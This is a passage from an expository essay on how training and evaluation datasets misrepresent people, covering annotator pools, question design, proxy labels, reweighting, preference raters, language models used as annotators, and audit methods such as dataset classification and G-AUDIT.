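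The vendors delivered 28,703 images, of which just over a third reached the published dataset. The vendors' charges and the fixed costs came to about $74 per published image, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. At the vendors' price alone, 100 billion images would cost more than a trillion dollars, and even at GeoDE's price they would cost over $100 billion. Commissioning can therefore supply tests, and perhaps additional training data for particular groups, but it can't replace scraping for the largest models.

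A model's average score on FHIBE does not estimate its accuracy for the world's population, because the contributors are volunteers with unknown inclusion probabilities. A 60-year-old in Nigeria who reads English and works for an online data vendor may differ from most Nigerians of that age. The photographs are also somewhat too easy. Contributors tend to stand close to the camera in the middle of the frame, and models did better on FHIBE than on web-scraped test sets on many tasks. Comparisons between groups within FHIBE are more trustworthy than its overall scores if the groups are large enough.

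### What developers disclose about language-model data

Outsiders can inspect the open datasets. C4 and FineWeb consist entirely of text from Common Crawl, and Dolma, the dataset behind the first OLMo language model, is 78% Common Crawl by number of documents. The developers of most leading commercial models publish no comparable account. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their main model. Twenty of the points concern data, including where it came from and which languages it contains. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the questions and added companies. Training data was among the topics on which companies revealed least. IBM scored 95, which suggests that secrecy is avoidable, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.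 No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

Information about filters is just as scarce. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones describe filtering in less detail than earlier ones. They found no mention of filtering for harmful content in the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, and only a few general sentences about it in the report on Google's Gemma. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

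It is therefore unknown whether the training data for current commercial models loses dialects and small languages as open datasets do. Developers may have replaced crude word lists with better classifiers. They may also add licensed text, conversations with users and text written by other models, each with its own sampling frame. Publishing the share of each language would answer part of the question, but not show the mix of dialects within English, which even auditors of open datasets can only estimate with an unreliable classifier.

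## Whose judgements do the labels record?

A dataset can include the right texts and images and still misrepresent people through its labels. The annotator pool, the people who supply the labels or ratings, is itself a sample, often a small one. Its make-up matters more when no test can settle the right answer. A biopsy can show whether a mole was malignant, and a bank's records show whether a borrower repaid, so when two annotators disagree about either, at least one is wrong. But no test can show whether a joke is offensive or which of two chatbot answers is better, so a label on such a question records an annotator's opinion.

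Even labels that seem factual can involve judgement. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, mention annotators who disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". They also describe image labellers in Venezuela who seemed to make errors because the Spanish translations of some English words cover a slightly different set of objects.

### One standard or a survey of opinion

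When people would label the same item differently, the instructions they are given determine what the labels mean. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which tell annotators to apply one written standard, from descriptive guidelines, which ask for their own views. A social media company needs prescriptive guidelines if it wants a model to enforce its content policy, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

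To compare the two, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators who had only a short definition disagreed about as much as those who gave their personal views, and largely about the same posts. A dataset built on a short definition therefore probably records personal opinions, even if its creators treat the labels as facts.

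When annotators follow detailed guidelines, who they are matters less and who wrote the guidelines matters more. Agreement of 94% shows that annotators applied a standard consistently, not that the public shares it. At least other people can read a written standard and dispute it. The same is true of Constitutional AI. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes this method, in which a language model judges and rewrites its own answers according to written principles.

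Descriptive labels bring all the problems of a survey. According to Röttger and colleagues, capturing the spread of opinion about a single text takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. One study they cite recruited 641 people but covered only 15 texts.

### Skewed pools and majority votes

Fleisig and colleagues report that US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online tasks, are disproportionately white and young. Often one person may supply any number of labels, so a few prolific workers can dominate a dataset.

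The more groups of annotators differ in their judgements, the more a skewed pool shifts the labels. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compares groups using Wikipedia comments that members of both groups had labelled. Women labelled 16.4% of the comments toxic and men 12.1%. For native and non-native speakers of English, the figures were 16.9% and 11.8%. About two-thirds of the annotators in this collection are men. At those rates, an even split between men and women would raise the share of "toxic" labels only slightly, from about 13.5% to 14.2%, though the effect on particular comments could be much larger.

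To measure each annotator's bias, the study used the majority's label as the truth. Fleisig and colleagues object that someone from the community a comment insults may understand it better than the other annotators do, in which case the majority may be wrong.

Majority voting can remove a minority's view from the labels even when the pool of annotators is perfectly representative. Suppose a comment insults a group that makes up 20% of the population, and everyone in the group finds it offensive but nobody else does. If five randomly chosen people vote, the comment gets the label "offensive" about 6% of the time. With fifteen people, the figure is 0.4%. Adding annotators makes the label a more reliable record of the majority's view.

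The obvious remedy is to keep every individual label and train the model to predict proportions, such as "20% of people would find this offensive". Many datasets don't allow this because their creators published only the combined label. The first release of HelpSteer2, a collection of ratings for chatbot answers, gave only the average of five annotators' scores, though *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that a later update added the individual scores. Even with a predicted proportion, a moderation system has to remove a comment or leave it up, so somebody must still decide how many objections are enough and whose objections count.

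### Question wording and order

Survey researchers get different answers when they ask whether a government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when they ask whether it should "allow" them. The wording of a question can also change the labels that annotators give. In one experiment that Fleisig and colleagues cite, annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited.

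Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested the effect of how questions are arranged on the screen. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that supplies participants for online studies, and randomly assigned each to one of five designs. Every design covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three annotators per tweet, and asked about both offensive language and hate speech.

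| Design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

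The random assignment makes differences between the annotators an unlikely explanation. The single screen produced the fewest positive labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect this design is also the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they gave fewer positive answers to whichever question came second, perhaps because they were tired.

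The team then trained a separate copy of BERT, a language model, on the labels from each of the five designs and tested every copy on the pooled labels. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples) varied modestly, from 77.2% to 80.2%, and the single-screen labels produced the worst model. The larger problem is that nobody can say whether 52% or 59% is the correct rate of offensive tweets, so either figure means little without a record of how the question was presented to annotators.

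### A label that measures the wrong thing

When developers cannot observe what they care about, they sometimes use a proxy label, a recorded quantity they hope will stand in for it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted what each patient's care would cost.

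Cost understates need for people who get less care. Suppose two equally ill patients each need $10,000 worth of treatment a year. One receives all of it, while the other has trouble getting appointments and receives $6,000 worth. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank the second patient as healthier. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients incurred higher costs than equally sick Black patients because access to care was unequal. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

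A more representative sample of patients would not have solved this, because every added record would have had the same flaw. Scoring the model separately for each group against the recorded label would not have revealed the flaw either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The remedy is to choose a better label, such as the number of active chronic conditions. That study found that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least distorted of three possible labels. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The size of the gap may differ elsewhere, but a cost label will have this flaw wherever equally sick people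 receive unequal care.

### Reweighting the annotators

If the label measures the right thing but some groups are underrepresented among the annotators, a developer can give those groups' labels more weight. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this by copying their labels, a method called Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR). In the paper's example, half of the population is type A, which is less likely to find a tweet offensive, and half is type B, which is more likely to. The dataset has six labels from type A and three from type B for every tweet.

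1. The post-stratification weight (population share over pool share) is 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for each type A label and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for each type B label.
2. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so the researchers multiply both by 4/3 to get whole numbers, 1 for type A and 2 for type B.
3. They round each weight and subtract 1 to get the number of extra copies. Type A labels get none, and each type B label gets one.

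Every tweet then has twelve labels, six from each type. Suppose that 30% of type A and 70% of type B find a tweet offensive, so the true figure is 50%. The original nine labels would average 43%, and the adjusted twelve 50%. But the copies add no new information. By Kish's formula for unequal weights, the twelve labels are only about as precise as eight independent ones.

To test the method, Eckman and colleagues simulated the annotators. They took twelve real labels for each of the 3,000 tweets from the screen-design experiment and calculated the share that marked the tweet offensive. They lowered this share by a fixed amount for type A and raised it by the same amount for type B, trying amounts from 5 to 30 percentage points. They used these probabilities to draw a balanced set of labels, with six from each type, and two unbalanced sets. They then trained RoBERTa, a model related to BERT,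 on each set and on the copied labels.

For offensive language, copying labels restored calibration, the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and the frequencies that occur. Models trained on unbalanced labels had larger calibration errors, which grew as the two types diverged, while the model trained on copied labels stayed close to the one trained on balanced labels. The F1 score hardly differed between the datasets, as one would expect, because it depends only on which side of the cut-off each prediction falls. If 80% of people find a tweet offensive, a skewed pool might lower the model's estimate to 73%, but the model would still classify the tweet as offensive. A developer who checks only F1 could therefore miss the effect of a skewed pool.

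The results for hate speech were unstable. When the types differed moderately, the model trained on balanced labels was worse calibrated than all the others, and copying didn't help. Eckman and colleagues blame the rarity of hate-speech labels and the design of their simulation. A probability cannot fall below zero, so if 5% of the real annotators saw hate speech in a tweet and the shift is 20 points, type A's probability is 0% and type B's is 25%. Even a balanced pool then averages 12.5% instead of 5%. On tweets that divided the real annotators roughly evenly, where this problem doesn't arise, copying seemed to help with hate speech too.

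The simulation is a sound check that the method works when two known types of annotator account for the whole difference, but it doesn't show whether real annotators divide so neatly.

### Who rates the answers of language models?

Developers also train language models on preference ratings. People choose the best of several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones. These groups of raters have often been very small. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, relied on 28 internal annotators, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts 115 annotators behind the 169,352 comparisons in a dataset from Anthropic, or about 1,470 comparisons each. It is hard to say who rates answers for current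 commercial models, because their developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022, according to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was the first large attempt to link ratings to detailed profiles of the raters. In late 2023 the researchers used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The sample included groups of about 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to census figures for age, sex and ethnicity. The matching was imperfect. The whole sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and all participants spoke English.

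Kirk and colleagues tested what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less, and panels from a single group tended to choose worse for everyone outside it. An average over the whole population could hide the second effect. Compared with panels of 100 representative Americans, panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that the US sample as a whole liked slightly better but non-white participants liked less. Even the most popular model was an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time, although participants saw at most four models at once.

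**Community Alignment.** Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that even well-recruited raters cannot show how their preferences differ if the replies they compare are too alike. For example, some people might prefer a religious reply to a message about bereavement and others a secular one, but if every reply on offer is secular, the ratings will not record the difference. To find out how common this problem is, they had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies that the researchers had selected to express different values, and their choices varied widely within every country. The English replies of 21 language models varied little, leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

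Four replies from the same model often offer no real choice. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of the four expressed traditional values, or none emphasised economic and physical security. Asking a model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%.

The team then trained models on PRISM's prompts, using another model as a rater that always favoured one set of values. Training on the usual replies barely shifted the models towards those values, even when the replies came from 21 different models. With the more varied replies, fine-tuned models beat their original versions in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. The same artificial rater judged these comparisons, so the result shows that varied replies make preferences easier to learn but doesn't show that real users would be happier.

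The Community Alignment dataset records the judgements of 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, hired through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour. They made 233,319 comparisons of varied replies, 66% of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how their opinions differ. These annotators are not the nationally representative sample from the YouGov survey, but a subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

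**HUMAINE.** In a newer and larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States compare 28 finished models, and weighted the results to census data. Age divided people more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55. The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to such participants and so has an interest in the conclusion that sampling matters. They have published the data, so others can check their results.

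### How much does matching the population achieve?

Demographic traits explain only part of why people disagree, which is one objection to this recruiting and weighting. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of hate-speech labels in which race helped predict an annotator's answers but gender and education did not. Social media use and opinions about whether toxic content is a problem were also strong predictors. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked ten people to choose the better action in a series of everyday situations, and the answers were consistent across all the demographic groups it recorded.

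Weighting removes bias only if the traits used are related to the labels, which is a good argument against balancing every dataset by the same standard list of traits. Eckman and colleagues advise developers to find out first which traits matter for the task. Some of these may be attitudes, such as how people feel about rude comments online. A census records age and sex but not such attitudes, so there may be no population figure to weight towards. Fleisig and colleagues add that people from different backgrounds should have a say even when they mostly agree.

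As in any survey, reweighting cannot add views that nobody in the pool holds, so no reweighting of PRISM will represent people who don't speak English. The only solution is to recruit them and to disclose their absence until then.

Collecting annotators' traits also reduces their privacy somewhat. PRISM records age, ethnicity, religion, employment and country of birth alongside conversations about subjects such as abortion. The researchers replaced names with codes and prohibited attempts to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that some risk remains. A developer could keep the traits private and publish only the weights, although Eckman and colleagues warn that even weights can raise confidentiality concerns. Small groups also do more of the work if developers need extra labels from them. Fleisig and colleagues consider this unfair unless the resulting models serve those groups better.

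### Language models as annotators

Language models label text much more cheaply than people do, and researchers now use them even for questions of opinion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models tend to agree with each other more than human annotators do, which can make a contested question look settled. The labels also depend on whose opinions the models reproduce.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 openly available models with 971 people who had rated the offensiveness, politeness or intimacy of short texts on a five-point scale. Most of the models matched the ratings of white annotators more closely than those of Black or Asian annotators, and the ratings of college-educated people more closely than those of people with less education. For models trained to follow instructions, the gap between white and Black annotators equalled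 moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point. Each text had only about six ratings, so one person often represented a whole group, which makes small groups look harder to match. When the researchers corrected for this, the gaps for the instruction-trained models shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, concluded from four datasets that the under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern. The three models they tested agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets, and the differences were at most about five percentage points. How much people disagreed about a text predicted whether a model would agree with any one of them far better than that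 person's group did. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found a small lean towards white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, using the same source of ratings, and Brown and colleagues show that this lean need not extend to other tasks.

Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling the model to answer as a member of a particular group, which seems like an easy correction, often makes matters worse. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far some groups' ratings actually differ from the average and how far the instruction moved the instruction-trained models' ratings.

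| Group and question | Real difference | Shift in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated one real difference, produced one that does not exist, and reversed a third. On offensiveness, instructing the models to answer as a Black annotator moved their ratings further from Black annotators' actual ratings. Versions of the same models without instruction training moved closer to nearly every group's ratings, so instruction training is a likely cause.

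*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) got a more favourable result by asking models what percentage of men, women or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. It compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. For women's opinions, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. This is a low bar, because if 30% of women find a comment toxic, the average of four women's yes-or-no answers is typically off by 23 percentage points. But many datasets have no more than five labels per text, so the comparison is fair in practice. The model's advantage disappears as the number of people grows, because more people bring the average closer to the truth, while repeated estimates from one model mostly repeat its errors. Amin and colleagues expect people to remain necessary for rare groups and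 for combinations of traits.

Researchers can also combine model labels with human ones. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) describes a method in which a language model labels everything, people label a small sample, and researchers use the differences to correct the model's average for each group. The method collects more human labels from the groups for which the model seems least accurate. On offensiveness, GPT-5.2's labels alone differed from the average rating of people over 50 by more than 24 percentage points with every prompt the researchers tried. With about 26 human labels from that age group, the error fell to 5.2 points. A plain random sample, with about 22 labels from the group, did nearly as well at 5.6 points and was more accurate across all ages (3.9 points against 6.0). Most of the improvement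 therefore came from collecting some human labels rather than from choosing which groups to collect more from.

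## How is a collected dataset inspected for signs of bias?

Developers can check a finished dataset for bias before they train the intended model on it. The easiest checks are counts that take a few minutes in a spreadsheet. The most demanding involve training extra models to find out what can be inferred from the images or texts about where they came from. These checks identify suspicious patterns, but a separate experiment is needed to show whether a model's results depend on them.

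### Counting groups and combinations of groups

The simplest check compares each group's share of the dataset with its share of the target population. If a group makes up 20% of the population, its share of a random sample of 1,000 will usually fall between 17.5% and 22.5%, so a share of 12% needs an explanation. In a dataset of a million, a share of 19.9% is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap that small hardly matters. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than a significance test.

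Developers also have to count combinations of traits, but testing many combinations produces false alarms. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used 54 combinations of age, sex and race. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about three of them even in a perfect random sample.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to compare the dataset's averages, percentiles and histograms with those of the target population. This requires a good estimate of the target population. Without one, a developer can still compare parts of the dataset with the whole. If older patients' tissue slides mostly come from one make of scanner, something has gone wrong in the collection, since the choice of scanner should have nothing to do with age. A difference in diagnoses between older and younger patients, however, may be true of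 the population.

A group's share of a dataset can also shrink after collection. Suppose a dataset has 800 patients from one group and 200 from another, and a blood test is missing for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. Deleting every incomplete record leaves 720 and 120 patients, so the second group's share falls from 20% to about 14%. A table of the final dataset would not show when the share fell, so developers should record each group's share after every processing step.

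### Comparing labels and quality across sources

The next check is to tabulate labels by source and by group. This would have shown that every skin-lesion image from SONIC was benign, and that malignant lesions in the Bogotá test images were much more common on lighter skin than on darker skin.

The table does not show what causes the difference. Malignant lesions may really be more common in one group, doctors may refer only that group's most worrying cases, or some of the diagnoses may be wrong. Only someone who knows how the clinics work can tell which. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* found that researchers often measured bias in data by unequal label counts and small minority groups. Some researchers tried to explain how the bias arose, but according to the review, most causes remained unclear because researchers had not analysed the context enough.

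Developers should also compare missing values and data quality between groups and sources. If one hospital measures a patient's temperature only when it suspects an infection, a missing temperature reflects both the patient's health and the hospital's practice. For images, developers can compare size, brightness, sharpness and compression, and for text, length and the share of garbled characters. Some of these checks can be automated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes a set of tools for X-rays, developed and tested on data from 39 centres in seven countries. But like the filters for web data, such tools can remove more of one group than of another.

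### Can a classifier tell where an example came from?

Counts cover only the attributes that someone chose to record. A more open-ended check is to mix the dataset with a reference sample from the target population and train a classifier to predict which source each example came from. If the dataset were a random sample of the same population, no classifier could do better than chance on new examples.

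Suppose 5% of the 1,000 skin images in a dataset show darker skin, compared with 20% of 1,000 images in the reference sample, and the two do not otherwise differ. The best way to tell which source an image came from is to guess "dataset" for lighter skin and "reference" for darker skin. This is right for 950 images from the dataset and 200 from the reference sample, or 57.5% of the total, compared with 50% for random guessing. A small group can therefore be underrepresented by a factor of four even when accuracy is only slightly above chance.

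The classifier's probabilities are more useful than its accuracy. In this example, 50 of the 250 darker-skin images come from the dataset, so the odds are 4 to 1 that a darker-skin image comes from the reference sample. These odds equal γ/α, or 0.20/0.05, the weight that would correct the shortage. A developer can look through the images with the highest odds to see which kinds of images the dataset is short of, even if nobody has recorded the attribute.

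Good reference samples are rare, so most published experiments compare datasets with one another. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 computer-vision datasets then in use. It identified the correct dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% by chance. On images cropped to show only cars, a classifier for five of the datasets was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Side views were overrepresented in one dataset and racing cars in another.

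Torralba and Efros list four likely reasons why collections differ:

- *Selection.* Collectors prefer certain kinds of image, such as street scenes.
- *Capture.* Photographers tend to frame the same object in similar ways.
- *Labels.* One annotator may write "grass" where another writes "lawn".
- *Negative examples.* A collection for recognising cars also needs pictures without cars, and these may cover little of the rest of the world.

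Bias in the negative examples is easy to overlook, because developers usually inspect the examples of the thing they want to recognise. When Torralba and Efros tested object detectors against negative examples pooled from six collections, performance fell by about 20% for three popular collections.

Much larger datasets still show these differences. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with YFCC (100 million images from the photo site Flickr), CC (12 million image–text pairs from the internet) and DataComp (a billion pairs from Common Crawl). A neural network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

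As a control, Liu and He drew three sets of images at random from YFCC alone. The network could memorise small training sets, but it did no better than chance on new images. Its success with the real datasets must therefore come from differences between them that also appear in new images.

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) finds that a classifier can fairly reliably tell apart texts from seven open datasets for language models, including C4 and FineWeb. All seven are broad collections drawn from Common Crawl, so much of the difference probably arises when developers extract, filter and deduplicate the text.

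### What the image classifiers pick up

If a classifier can tell which dataset an image came from, the result is hard to interpret without knowing which features it relies on. Datasets represent the world differently if one has more weddings and another has more product photographs. A difference only in how their creators compressed the files is less serious, although a model can still learn to use compression as a shortcut when it is linked to the label.

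Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed different kinds of information from the images in YFCC, CC and DataComp and trained a new classifier each time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| A map of which kind of object fills each part | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
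| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| One average colour for the whole image | 48.5% |
| Nothing (chance) | 33.3% |

The caption result is the most informative, because a caption contains almost no information about the image's file format. Zeng and colleagues also found that YFCC has darker images and more outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has many digital graphics.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the classifiers used to identify an image's source dataset mostly recognise its resolution. The datasets contain images of different sizes, and resizing them all to one size leaves faint traces of the original size. They trained three classifiers on the same datasets, then showed them computer-generated textures with no content. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the classifiers assigned between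 746 and 831 to DataComp. Shrinking every real image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224 by 224 lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%.

In another test, they shrank and re-enlarged a copy of each image, subtracted the original from it, and trained classifiers on the difference alone. Accuracy rose to between 88% and 89%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference images still contain the edges of objects, and object outlines alone gave 73% accuracy in the other study.

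To measure differences in content, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a model whose representation of an image depends little on the image's resolution. They grouped these representations into three clusters without using dataset labels. The clusters matched the datasets for only 47% of images, and the researchers conclude that most of the apparent bias disappears when the effect of resolution is removed.

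I think this conclusion goes too far. Clustering finds the largest divisions among images, which need not be the ones that separate the datasets. Suppose one dataset is half landscapes and half weddings, and another is half landscapes and half office portraits. Two clusters would probably divide landscapes from people and match the datasets no better than chance, yet a classifier could identify the source of 75% of the images. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten clusters with similar results, but ten is still very few for images as varied as those on the web. A simple classifier trained on the source labels reached 67% with the same DINOv2 descriptions. That result and the 64% from captions suggest that the datasets differ considerably in content and that resolution accounts for much of the remaining accuracy.

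Developers should run the test on captions or similar descriptions as well as on the images. Even then, the result can show that two datasets differ, but not which one is closer to the target population. Torralba and Efros point out that comparing a dataset with the visual world would require another dataset of that world, which might also be biased.

### Predicting the label from too little

Dataset classification can miss problems in the relationship between inputs and labels. A partial-input test checks for these by hiding the part of the input that a model should need to predict the label. If a model can still predict the label, something else in the dataset reveals it.

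The test is well known from natural language inference, a task in which a model is given two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In a hypothesis-only test, the model is given only the second sentence, the hypothesis. This should not be enough to predict the answer, because a hypothesis such as "Nobody is outside" contradicts some first sentences and follows from others.

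The second sentence of a pair can be enough to predict the label better than chance if the people who wrote these sentences to order fell into habits. Suppose there are 1,000 examples of each of three labels, and a negative word such as "nobody" appears in 40% of the second sentences labeled "contradiction" and 5% of the rest. A program that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds such a word, and "follows" otherwise, will be right for 400 contradictions and 950 of the sentences that follow. That is 45% of the 3,000 examples, compared with 33% by chance, without using the first sentences. If the labels are not equally common, the program's accuracy has to exceed the share of the most common label instead.

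For skin images, the equivalent is to cover the lesion. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments by Bissoto and colleagues that removed medically relevant features from skin images and measured how well a model could still classify the lesions. A model can score well on this test even if the dataset is unbiased, because the surrounding skin may show age or sun damage, which really are related to cancer risk. A biased dataset can also produce a poor score, because the shortcut may be in the removed part or may work only in combination with it.

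One can also try to predict the label from the recorded attributes alone, without the images. In the earlier example of two hospitals, a program given only the hospital would label 95% of the lesions correctly. But such a shortcut can harm a model only if the images reveal which hospital they came from.

### How G-AUDIT scores possible shortcuts

G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), measures both conditions for each recorded attribute. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the study, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). The ICT&health article adds to the example of clinics with different cameras that one clinic often placed a ruler next to the lesion, so a model could also learn to associate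 rulers with cancer.

An attribute's *utility* is how much it reveals about the label. G-AUDIT measures this with mutual information, which is based on entropy. The entropy H(Y) of a label Y is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the example:

H(Y) = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of each label. It is 1 for two equally common labels and 0 if every example has the same one. For an attribute A,

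utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. In the first two-hospital dataset, half of the lesions are malignant, so H(Y) is 1. Within each hospital the split is 95/5, which has an entropy of 0.29, so the utility of "hospital" is 0.71. After the team draws equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions from each hospital, the utility is 0. G-AUDIT also rescales the result and subtracts the amount expected by chance, so that attributes with many possible values do not get an unfair advantage.

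*Detectability* is how well the attribute can be read from the input:

1. Divide the dataset into several parts.
2. Train a model on all the parts except one to predict the attribute from the image, text or table.
3. Use it to predict the attribute for the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the attribute and the predictions.

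An attribute that scores high on both may be a shortcut. A real symptom would also score high on both, so someone with medical knowledge has to tell the two apart.

Detectability can be misleading when the label affects the input, as a disease affects how a lesion looks. A model might then appear to detect an attribute by recognising the disease and guessing the attribute that usually goes with it. Pavlak and colleagues, who developed an earlier version of the method, demonstrated this by inventing an attribute that changed nothing in the images but was more common among malignant lesions. Models predicted it well above chance. The solution is to measure detectability separately among malignant and benign lesions, and the apparent detectability disappeared when the researchers did this.

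The correction would be a mistake when the inputs cause the label, as when a patient's condition determines whether they survive. Suppose injuries and infections are unrelated but both can be fatal. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had an infection, so looking only at deaths would create a link between the two that does not exist in the whole population. In these cases, G-AUDIT calculates detectability across all examples.

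Pavlak and colleagues also tested the method on real changes to images, such as added noise and compression. It detected 32 of 36 combinations of type of change and strength of its link to the label. The four it missed all involved very light compression, which had almost no effect on the models trained on those images. Among changes with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage, so measuring both utility and detectability is useful.

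### What the audits found

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, with "malignant" or "benign" as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
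| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes have no medical meaning, but they can reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. They were detectable even after the team had resized every image to the same dimensions, which supports Saleknia and Sabokrou's finding that resizing leaves traces.

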